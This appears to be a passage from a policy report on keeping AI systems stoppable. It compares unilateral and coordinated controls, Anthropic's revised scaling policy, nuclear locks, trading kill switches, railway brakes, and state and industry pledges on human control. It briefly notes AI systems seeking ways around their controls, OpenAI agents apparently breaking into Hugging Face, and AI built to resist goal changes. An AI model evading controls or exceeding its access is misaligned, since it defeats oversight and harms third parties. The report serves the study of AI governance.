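A party that openly keeps its controls without waiting for a deal may reassure its rivals. In the game, this can work when c is between 1 and 2, because a rival then prefers to keep its own controls if it is confident enough that the first party will do the same. It fails in a prisoner's dilemma, because a rival gains by removing its controls even when it is certain that the first party will keep theirs.

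*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) addresses a related problem, which is how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Otherwise, an adversary might start a war to prevent the United States from getting such AI first. "Restraint" here refers to how a state uses AI, not to whether it keeps off switches.

They find such a promise hard to make believable for two reasons. A country that gained overwhelming power might no longer care about penalties that seem serious today, and its leaders or their intentions might change. Spending a lot of money to show good faith doesn't solve this. An aggressive government would gain even more than a peaceful one from avoiding an early war, so it would be willing to spend the money too.

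Patell and Guest see more promise in a deposit that the United States would lose if it broke its word. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it had little control over and use them remotely. If it attacked an adversary, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. Patell and Guest admit that this is far outside normal national security policy, and that a country with powerful enough AI might take the chips back.

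But an imperfect promise can still help, because rivals are uncertain about more than American intentions. Suppose an adversary sees a 50 per cent chance that AI could give any country such dominance, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get there first, and a 40 per cent chance that it would then attack. The combined chance of an American attack is 10 per cent. If American promises cut the 40 per cent to 20, the combined chance falls to 5 per cent, which might be low enough for the adversary to decide against war. If the adversary were certain of the first two points, the same promises would still leave a 20 per cent chance of attack.

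This supports the idea that acting alone can do some good, but it is hard to apply to off switches. Developers and governments already want models that follow instructions, so Patell and Guest think spending on instruction-following may do little to demonstrate restraint unless the government also publicly promises it. The same is true of an off switch that a country would want anyway. A switch can reassure a rival about accidents but not about deliberate attacks, and the rival might fear an AI weapon more if its owner can reliably direct it.

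One way of reassuring rivals could weaken human control. The United States might try to build AI systems that would permanently refuse to help with an attack on another country's survival and would pass this refusal on to any systems they helped create. Patell and Guest warn that this would probably mean deliberately suppressing people's ability to change the systems' goals. To make its promise believable, the country would give up some of its ability to redirect its own AI, and nobody could easily correct a mistake the designers had made.

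### Does restraint hand the lead to the less careful?

If only careful developers slow down, careless ones may end up building the most powerful systems. In February 2026 Anthropic gave this as its main reason for changing a pledge about pausing the training and release of models. Halting a system that has gone wrong is a different kind of control, but the same reasoning would apply to any control that slows a developer down.

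The previous version of Anthropic's policy specified which safeguards the company needed before training or releasing more capable models. For example, if a model required a certain standard of security against theft and Anthropic hadn't yet met it, the company would pause training of any model at least as capable. In the new version, Anthropic argued that one developer pausing while others continued could make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

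Anthropic now promises to delay development or release in two situations, both involving models that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, leading research teams. If it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model, it would delay until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. If it had strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, could make that argument, it would delay until its own safeguards were at least as good as theirs.

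These conditions fit the theory well. A developer with a clear lead can withstand being exploited for a while, as Britain could because the sea protected it. The promise to match careful competitors is the strategy of a developer whose c is between 1 and 2.

Opinions differ on how much Anthropic gave up. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped its pledge, and quoted an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, point out that a footnote in the old policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent safeguards.

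In their view, the starting point changed. Anthropic used to start with strong future safeguards, which it could weaken if others didn't match them. It now starts with weaker ones, which it will strengthen if others do or if it has a clear lead. If no developer can tell what the others are doing, only the old rule leaves strong safeguards in place. Anthropic didn't lower the safeguards it already had. In April it added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too, and it kept that wording in the July 2026 version.

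The illustrative figures for five developers help to test Anthropic's argument. If four have no controls and the fifth, more careful one stops work, the yearly chance of disaster is 7.8 per cent. If the careful developer continues with its controls, the chance is 7.9 per cent. Continuing is then worthwhile if its research and example reduce each rival's risk from 2 per cent to below 1.95. If it drops its controls to keep up, the chance is 9.6 per cent, and it would have to reduce each rival's risk to about 1.5 per cent to make up for that. Anthropic's reasoning therefore supports continuing with controls much better than continuing without them.

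A careful developer can influence its rivals for the better. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first policy in 2023, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since done the same. But a careful developer can also do harm if the added competition makes the others hurry. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, with full enmity and µ at 1, a fifth team raises the chance of disaster from 75 to 80 per cent. Nobody has good evidence on which effect is larger, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in believing that its presence makes the industry safer.

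Williams and Freund accept that the collective problem is real, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a pledge that Anthropic would probably not have kept. But they think a pause would have been a believable sign that the company considered the danger serious, and might have pushed governments to act. They also think other companies may treat the change as permission to weaken their own promises. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports a harsher reaction from outsiders who believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't.

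Williams and Freund also argue that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation that binds everyone. Their conclusion follows from Anthropic's own reasoning, which also underlies calls later in 2026 for developers to coordinate the pace of their work.

Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors may rarely take effect, because it requires strong evidence about all of them. If Anthropic had four careful competitors and an independent 90 per cent chance of getting strong evidence about each, it would have evidence about all four only 66 per cent of the time. In the remaining third of cases, the promise would not require Anthropic to delay, even though every competitor was careful.

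## Have rivals accepted the same safety controls before?

Rivals have adopted similar safety controls before, but seldom by agreement with each other. The United States put locks on its nuclear weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. Stockbrokers and railway companies accepted emergency controls after regulators required them of everyone in their industries.

### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

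A permissive action link, or PAL, is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. In outline, a coded switch interrupts the electrical circuits that arm the weapon, and the code closes the switch. Early models took a four-digit code, while later ones take up to twelve digits and disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. Engineers also learned to put the lock deep inside the weapon, so that a thief who tried to wire around it would ruin the weapon.

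The weapon stays useless unless someone with authority acts, which is the reverse of how a stop button works. It is more like an AI agent whose keys expire unless a separate system renews them.

The Americans worried first about the weapons they had sent to Europe. Inspectors who visited air bases in Germany and Turkey found foreign pilots in planes loaded with working American nuclear bombs. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot any pilot who tried to take off without permission, and Harold Agnew, a physicist with the group, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

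According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, President Kennedy stopped sending nuclear weapons to NATO allies until plans for the locks were under way. In the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), he ordered them for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those held by American forces. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had set out four possible aims, each harder than the one before:

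- to stop a single deranged person from firing a weapon
- to meet the legal and political requirements for US control
- to prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis or a battle
- to make a weapon useless to anyone who seized it by force.

Wiesner thought existing precautions already partly met the first aim. The last aim would require a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tampered with the lock. He recommended installing the available equipment and improving it later.

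The United States paid for the locks, even on weapons meant for allied forces. Wiesner's estimate for the full programme appears to be $23.4 million, with installation finished by August 1964. The allies lost any chance of firing the weapons on their own authority. American commanders feared the locks would reduce readiness, since a locked weapon is useless if its code doesn't arrive. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could improve both safety and readiness.

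Wiesner answered that commanders could hold the codes at any level, and that in an emergency they could release them to the American officer guarding the weapon, which would make it as ready as an unlocked one. The military came to accept the locks partly because they let it spread the weapons out in a crisis, so that an enemy couldn't easily destroy or capture them, and still control their use.

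The locks therefore made sense for the United States whatever the Soviet Union did, just as controls do for a developer in the two-player game when c is above 2. They also made it easier to station nuclear weapons abroad. An AI company might likewise give an agent wider access once it trusts that it can stop the agent, which would undo some of the gain in safety.

The locks spread slowly, even though a president had ordered them. In 1974, during a quarrel between two NATO members, the US Secretary of Defense learned that many of the smaller nuclear weapons in the region still had no locks. The military took two more years to finish installing them. At missile silos in the United States, the unlocking code was reportedly eight zeros. If so, a president could have been truthfully told that his missiles had locks and wrongly concluded that they were secure.

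### What the United States shared

An unauthorised Soviet launch would have killed Americans, so the United States had good reason to want locks on Soviet weapons too. American officials began describing the locks publicly in 1962, and the government later offered design details to other nuclear powers. By one account, it approached the Soviet Union as early as 1971, but the Soviets were not interested because they relied on people watching other people. A former Soviet general has implied that his side had technical locks at some point.

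The United States shared less with China and Pakistan. It reportedly turned down a Chinese request for the technology in the 1990s. After 2001 it gave Pakistan equipment and training to protect its nuclear weapons, but not the locks.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) treats the locks as a precedent for making a competitor safer to protect oneself, and credits earlier contact between experts with making such cooperation possible. But it warns that helping China make its AI safer could also make that AI more capable. It suggests that discussing risk-management procedures or incident reports may be less risky than technical cooperation.

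How serious this problem is depends on the control. Knowing how to lock a bomb does little to make the bomb more powerful, and knowing how to sign a stop command or issue keys that expire does little to make an AI system more capable. A method for training a model to follow instructions more reliably is harder to share safely, because it would also make the model more useful for whatever its owner wants, including an attack.

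Neither side could inspect the other's controls, since a PAL sits inside a weapon whose design is secret. The Soviet Union shared the fear of unauthorised launches but developed its own way of preventing them. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter on the Soviet and Russian arsenal, the country's leader could not issue a launch order until the early-warning system had sent a "missile attack" signal. To strike first, he and the defence minister would have had to order officers to create that signal by hand, so he couldn't start a nuclear war alone. The chapter cautions that almost no information about the Russian command system is public.

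### Perimeter and the human decision

The Soviet Union also automated part of its retaliation. Its Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, was meant to ensure that Soviet missiles could still strike back after an attack had killed the country's leaders and cut its communications. Command rockets carrying transmitters would fly over the missile bases for 20 to 50 minutes and broadcast the launch order and codes. Missiles in silos could then launch without any action by their crews.

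Sources disagree about whether a person had to launch the command rockets. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) includes an interview with Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces. He said that light, radioactivity and pressure together would trigger the rockets, with "no need for anyone to push a button". When the interviewer asked about a false alarm from an earthquake, he replied that the system was off and that people would activate it only in a crisis. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, gave The Independent a similar account based on interviews with Russian scientists who had developed the system. He said the Kremlin would activate it with a coded message, and sensors would then trigger the rockets.

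*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* gives a different account of Perimeter. Under the original plan, someone could switch the system on at the first warning of an attack, and the rockets would launch automatically unless an order to stop arrived within a set time. The Soviets later rejected this plan and, "by all indications", never deployed the automatic version, partly because they feared they might be unable to stop it. In this account, a person at the central command post or a reserve one has to order the launch. That person can act without the country's leader only if contact with him has been lost, detectors have registered nuclear explosions on national territory, and he gave permission beforehand.

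Two other accounts include a human decision. A 2012 West Hawaii Today article about the former Soviet missile officer Valery Yarynich describes a handful of duty officers in deep concrete bunkers who might have had to decide whether to retaliate. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation summarises a 2009 *Wired* report in which one man in a bunker with a launch button would make the decision.

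These accounts aren't fully independent, because the chapter lists Yarynich's writings among its sources. Korobushin had been responsible for the missile forces' control systems and should have known how Perimeter worked. But his account comes from notes on a conversation of about an hour, and he may have been describing a design the Soviets never put into service. In all the detailed accounts, people had to switch the system on. The evidence that a person also had to launch the rockets is fairly good but not conclusive.

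If the chapter is right, the Soviet military gave up an automatic weapon because it might not have been able to stop the weapon, and did so without any promise from the United States. But this restraint could not reassure the Americans while Perimeter was secret. Yarynich called the secrecy "utter stupidity", since a system for retaliation deters only an adversary who knows about it. A human safeguard, too, can reassure only rivals who know it exists. Continued secrecy about such systems also makes it hard to judge current pledges to keep people in charge of nuclear launches.

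Korobushin's figures also show how a fast system can leave time for a slow human decision. He said that radar would confirm an attack about 14 minutes before the first warhead landed. An order took 13 seconds to travel from Moscow to the launch sites, and the missiles needed 60 seconds to get ready. That left the leaders nearly 13 minutes to decide. The Soviets gained this time by speeding up the steps before and after the decision. An AI company can do the same by automating its alarms and its shutdown procedure.

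### Kill functions in automated trading

Regulators in the United States and Europe have made all traders accept emergency controls, even though traders compete over millionths of a second and so have a strong motive to skip anything that slows them down.

Since January 2018, Article 12 of the European Union's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has required every investment firm that trades by algorithm to have a "kill functionality", which lets it immediately cancel any or all of its unfilled orders at any trading venue. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. The function doesn't reverse completed trades, so it would not have rid Knight Capital of the shares it had already bought.

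The American rule applies earlier, before an order reaches an exchange. In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), which requires brokers to have automatic checks that block an order if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit or appears to be a mistake. The broker has to control these checks itself and can't leave them to its customer.

Before the rule, some brokers let customers send orders to an exchange in the broker's name without such a check, which was called "naked access". Customers liked it because it was fast. Suppose a check takes five microseconds and two customers of different brokers react to the same news at the same instant. If only one broker checks its orders, its customer's order arrives five microseconds after the other and loses the trade. Customers would soon leave that broker, even if its checks were sensible.

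If both brokers have to check, both orders arrive five microseconds later and neither customer loses their place. The rule removes the advantage of skipping checks. Brokers can still compete to make the checks faster, which does no harm as long as the checks still catch bad orders.

This works because traders can't easily avoid the rule. They need a broker to reach an American exchange, and the regulator can fine that broker or bar it from the business. Each firm pays for its own controls, but its rivals do too, so it can pass some of the cost on to customers without losing them. Small firms probably find this harder, because much of the software's cost doesn't depend on the size of the firm.

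Regulators can examine a firm's records and written procedures, and firms must review their controls every year, but this doesn't guarantee that the controls work. Knight had been subject to the American rule for about a year when its router malfunctioned, and the regulator set out what was missing only afterwards. The common rule had removed a competitive reason for weak controls, but it didn't stop Knight from being careless.

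### Brakes on American trains

Perez traces the law of stopping machines back at least to the Safety Appliance Act of 1893, in which Congress required railways that crossed state lines to fit continuous brakes so that a train's engineer "can control its speed". These brakes use an air pipe running from car to car, which lets the engineer slow all the cars from the locomotive. Without them, brakemen had to climb along the roofs of moving freight cars and turn a wheel on each one.

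A railway gained little from fitting these brakes if other railways did not. Freight cars travelled over many companies' tracks, so its cars were mixed with other companies' cars, and a single car without a pipe left the engineer unable to brake any car behind it. Suppose only one company has fitted the brakes, and it owns a fifth of all cars. If workers assemble trains at random, the chance that the engineer can brake the first three cars is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or less than 1 per cent. If four-fifths of all cars have the brakes, the chance is 51 per cent.

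The railways were therefore in much the same position as Rousseau's stag hunters. Each had more reason to buy brakes if it expected the others to buy them too. The Act gave them a common deadline of January 1898, which the regulator later extended to August 1900. A railway that delayed risked a fine of $100 for each violation. Other railways could also refuse its cars if they lacked compatible brakes, because the Act gave that right to any railway that had equipped enough of its own cars.

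The railways paid for the equipment, and their customers presumably bore part of the cost. Checking was easy because an inspector could walk along a train, see which cars had the pipe, and test whether the brakes worked.

The effect on safety is harder to measure. The number of workers hurt while coupling cars fell from about 11,000 a year in the early 1890s to a little over 2,000 in 1902, even though the railways employed more people by then. This is weak evidence about brakes, because most of the improvement probably came from automatic couplers, which the same Act required and which meant that workers no longer had to step between moving cars.

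Other factors make the Act's effect on safety harder to measure. Some railways had begun to install both devices before the Act and might have continued without it. Congress tightened the rules on reporting accidents in 1901, so the earlier and later counts may not be fully comparable. Better brakes also allowed companies to run longer and faster trains, which would have offset some of the gain in safety. The Act is therefore stronger evidence that a law can make competitors adopt the same control than it is of how many lives the brakes saved.

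### Which conditions apply to AI?

Self-interest also gives AI developers a reason to adopt controls that barely slow their systems. A developer benefits from being able to revoke an agent's keys, just as the United States benefited from locking its bombs, and neither needs a rival's permission or promise. The comparison fails for slower controls, such as requiring human approval. Commanders could make a locked bomb almost as ready as an unlocked one by releasing the code in advance, but a company can't eliminate the time its agent spends waiting for approval without giving up the approval itself.

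Trading is the better model for those slower controls, because a common regulator made every competitor accept the same delay. The United States or the European Union could require the same delay of all developers that sell in its market, including foreign ones. Businesses could also copy the railways and refuse to deal with developers that lack the control. For example, cloud providers could decline to run agents that have no tested shutdown, and large customers could decline to buy them.

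That pressure has limits. A developer that has its own data centres and uses a model only for internal research doesn't need a cloud provider or customers. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can run them without asking anyone. No regulator has authority over both the American and Chinese governments, and neither government would willingly let the other inspect its military systems.

Visible hardware is the feature of earlier controls that carries over least to AI. Inspectors can find a large data centre, but they can't tell by looking at it whether its staff could stop every copy of a model running inside. OpenAI took ten days to find the last copy of its research model. In this respect, an AI shutdown system is more like a PAL, the coded lock on a nuclear weapon, than a train brake. An outsider might confirm that the shutdown system exists without knowing whether it is effective,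 just as they might see that a weapon has a PAL without knowing whether its code is eight zeros.

AI also differs from all three precedents in two ways that make a common standard harder to maintain. First, AI systems may look for ways around their controls. Trains and trading programs don't, and the designers of PALs had to worry about human thieves rather than the weapon itself. Second, AI models are replaced quickly, and a control that works on one model might not work on later ones. The railways had seven years to fit brakes that remained useful for decades, but an AI developer that took that long to install a shutdown system would have replaced its models many times before it finished.

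## What have states and developers promised one another about human control?

States and AI developers have made many promises about human control, but most don't require anyone to be able to stop a running system. A government can keep a promise of "human control" by having a person approve an action before it starts. A way to halt the action after it starts is harder to build and much harder for a rival to confirm.

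### What the US military requires of itself

The US Department of Defense has made one of the clearest commitments to being able to stop its AI systems. In February 2020 it adopted five ethical principles for AI. The last, that systems should be "governable", commits the department to building in "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The principle covers supply software as well as weapons. But it doesn't set a time limit for stopping a system or require the department to practice doing so, so a stop that came too late to prevent the harm could still satisfy it.

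US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, deals with weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves. Such weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgment when deciding where and when to release the weapon, so a person doesn't have to approve each attack.

Its design rules require that operators have clear procedures for switching a weapon's functions on and off. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, and if it can't, it must break off or request an operator's input before continuing. Senior officials review many of these weapons before development and again before use, although the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

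Both commitments bind only American forces, and the department can rewrite them. An officer who ignores them may face discipline, but they give other countries no right to complain. The commitments may soon apply to many more weapons. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones. In June, Senator Mark Kelly had introduced two bills meant to preserve human judgement and accountability in the military's use of AI. Congress hasn't passed either, but a future secretary would find a statute harder to undo than the department's own commitments.

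### The 2023 declaration on military AI

In 2023 the United States invited other countries to accept similar language in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than 50 states endorsed it, agreeing that militaries should have safeguards against failure, including the ability to respond to unintended behaviour, "for example by disengaging or deactivating deployed systems".

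The declaration therefore recommends a working way to stop AI systems but doesn't strictly require one. It isn't legally binding and provides for no inspections or penalties. Many of the states that endorsed it are American allies, and neither China nor Russia endorsed it. It may help allied forces agree on how to halt systems they use together, but it does little to reassure the United States and its main rivals about each other.

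### The talks on autonomous weapons

A binding treaty could close that gap if the rivals joined it. States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols already restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what, when or where it will strike.

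The convention's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, gave a group of government experts two more years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026. His disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity.

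About 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons fairly soon. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had jointly proposed formal negotiations on a treaty to prohibit or restrict them. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new measure. LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site, cites The Guardian's report that Russia dragged out the talks to prevent stricter limits. It counts Ukraine, which is at war with Russia, among the countries that supported a protocol or were open to one.

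Votes in the UN General Assembly show how widely states support new rules, but its resolutions aren't binding. In December 2024 the Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. The United States voted for that resolution and against its successor a year later. In October 2026, 163 states in the Assembly's disarmament committee supported a resolution calling for negotiations (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

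The supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as other groups of states did for anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and China joined neither of those treaties. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might still make these weapons less acceptable, but its members would accept limits that the largest military powers had not.

### Does existing law already require a stop?

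Opponents of a new treaty argue that the existing laws of war are enough. Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions does require attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. Commanders who deliberately attack civilians can face prosecution for war crimes, a heavier sanction than anything in the voluntary pledges.

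But the duty depends on someone noticing the mistake and still being able to act. The mistake may never "become apparent" if nobody is watching the weapon, and an operator who does see it may be unable to call off the attack if the weapon has no radio link. New rules could require states to build weapons that let operators carry out the existing duty.

China has proposed a ban that depends partly on whether people can stop a weapon. In papers submitted to the convention's experts in 2018 and 2022, it listed features of the weapons it considered unacceptable, including that nobody could end the weapon's operation once it had started, that no human took part at any stage, and that the weapon could teach itself to exceed what people expected. The papers suggest that a weapon must have all of these features to fall under the ban. If so, even a crude off switch would make a weapon legal, which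 would give states a reason to fit a switch but not to make sure that it works in battle.

### Why militaries resist a stop

An enemy will try to exploit any means of stopping a weapon. Suppose a commander sends a drone to spend 30 minutes searching 100 square kilometres for enemy radars. While the radio link works, an operator can call the drone back if it turns towards a civilian airport's radar. The enemy then jams the link. If the drone is designed to give up when it loses contact, the enemy can defeat every such drone with a jammer, but if it is designed to carry on, nobody can stop it.

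The company in the cloud example faces a similar choice when it gives its agent keys that expire, but only an attacker would benefit from making the renewal system fail. In war, the enemy will almost certainly attack the link. Autonomy appeals to militaries partly because it lets a weapon work without the link, so requiring every weapon to obey a recall signal would remove much of that appeal.

Limits on time and area work without a radio link. If the commander allows only 10 minutes and 20 square kilometres, the drone covers 200 square-kilometre-minutes instead of 3,000. It should then meet about one-fifteenth as many things it could mistake for a target, if these appear at random. It will also meet fewer real targets. The rule in Directive 3000.09 about staying within the intended time and area is a limit of this type. It limits the damage from a deviation but doesn't let anyone correct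 one.

### Human control over nuclear weapons

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi met in Lima, and the White House reported that they had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China published a similar account. The statement covers the two countries' own decisions. It isn't a treaty, and the leaders set no penalty for breaking it.

The commitment allows a lot of automation. Software could detect the missiles, estimate where they will land and recommend a response, and the president would still make "the decision". The Patriot crews of 2003 were formally able to decide too, but they had little information beyond their software's output. The United States, Britain and France had made a broader promise in 2022, to keep human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons, which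 also covers the warning that the president receives and the transmission of the order.

Neither version of the pledge provides a way to stop something already under way, which is what the engineer needs. Nobody can call back a ballistic missile after launch, so human control has to come beforehand, as it does with a coded lock. That suits nuclear weapons, because the danger lies in launching them and a delay usually leaves time to reconsider. The pledge is a poor model for AI agents, which people often have good reason to start and later need to halt.

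Attempts to extend the commitment have met resistance. In 2025 more than 100 states supported a General Assembly resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, but the United States and Russia voted against it. India told the Assembly's disarmament committee on 19 October 2026 that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but stated this only as a principle. News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports that India was ready to turn its promise not to use nuclear weapons first into a multilateral legal agreement.

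When the leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they had an opportunity to include Russia in a promise about human control. Their joint statement repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) lists the other main points as reform of the United Nations, petroleum production and the International Criminal Court. Vladimir Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The planned dialogue could cover human control, but the leaders gave no date for it.

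### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

President Trump and President Xi discussed military AI in a separate meeting that day. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described the result on television the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". (SI, or "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.) He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and that nobody should launch a major operation "without a human being involved".

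These phrases mean different things. "Any military decisions" would include a ship's defences shooting down a missile within seconds, while "major military actions" probably would not. "Involved" could mean that a person approves each target or that a general signed the plan a week earlier. If the promise covers only major actions, it would change very little for either country, because leaders would be unlikely to let software decide to start a major operation anyway. It would also leave out fast, local fighting, where the temptation to remove people is greatest.

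China's account is broader. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". This wording isn't limited to military uses, but it describes a shared aim more than a rule. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

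Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. Bessent insisted that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", but in the same interview he called Chinese models dangerous and said that the United States "must stay ahead". Trump said that "whoever wins SI wins". A government that believes this has a strong reason to accept only promises that don't slow it down.

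### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China have a more practical arrangement for accidents. After Xi visited Washington in September 2026, they announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical except that China's calls the subject AI. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and China promised it "in November".

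On 10 November Bessent said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI at the summit, so the leaders at least met the deadline. China promised more cooperation on AI in its summary, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. It is unclear whether officials also held a working session and exchanged any testing methods.

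The two countries must communicate through the channel, but the published texts don't require either of them to stop anything. Two days before the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the governments hadn't said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

The United States and China also need to decide what counts as an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology consultant Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country could trigger a warning. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The attack on Hugging Face would clearly have met Triolo's threshold, but perhaps not Chan's.

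The channel would be more useful if, besides warnings, it carried questions from victims who don't know who attacked them, because a government can't warn of a problem it doesn't yet know about. Suppose Hugging Face had been a Chinese company. OpenAI didn't identify its own agents as the likely attackers until 20 July, nine days after the break-in began, so the US government could have had nothing to report until then. But Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. If Chinese officials had asked the US government about it when Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, OpenAI could have recognised it up to four days earlier.

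Triolo adds that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The United States has no such general federal rule, and California's law gives companies 15 days to report. Companies and governments may also hesitate to admit an accident to a rival that could treat it as an attack or learn something valuable about the model. Triolo thinks the channel could help in periods of tension but will last only if both sides protect sensitive information.

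### What developers have promised

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and to explain what it would do if a model reached them. Each also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't bring the risks below its thresholds.

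The companies have promised to hold back a dangerous model before its release, but a company could keep that promise and still have no tested way to shut down a model that turned out to be dangerous after release. Each company also sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them, so it can loosen its policy without obviously breaking the promise.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September 2026, signed by Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. An auditor could check whether a company is able to shut down its models, which would be better than relying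 on the company's own assurance, but none of the three measures is itself a way to shut a model down.

A voluntary promise can have legal consequences. US consumer law prohibits deceptive claims, so a company that advertised a shutdown capability it didn't have might face legal action. The risk would be lower if the company had promised only "internal controls", because a court would struggle to decide what that required.

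| Promise | Who made it | Does it require a working stop? | If someone breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Governable" principle and Directive 3000.09 | US Department of Defense | Yes, for many of its own systems | Internal discipline |
| Political Declaration (2023) | More than 50 states | It recommends one | No penalty |
| Biden-Xi statement (2024) | United States and China | No, it calls for a human decision before nuclear use | No penalty |
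| Seoul commitments (2024) | Sixteen companies at first | No, it limits development and release | Mainly damage to reputation |
| Incident channel (2026) | United States and China | No, it provides for communication | No published penalty |
| White House Accord (2026) | Six companies | Not in the measures reported | No legal penalty |
| Trump-Xi understanding (2026) | United States and China | No, it calls for human involvement | No published penalty |

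The commitments that mention deactivation come from one military and a group of states that doesn't include that military's main rivals. Rivals have used broader language in their agreements with each other, partly because neither side would want to describe its weapons' shutdown controls to the other, and a detailed promise has limited value if nobody can check it. Rivals could still promise to test their shutdown controls regularly without revealing how they work, but they have not publicly made such a promise.

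### Calls to slow down together

Some people who build AI want a stronger agreement. In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face, 1,293 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement calling for an international capacity to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to Perez, the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind.

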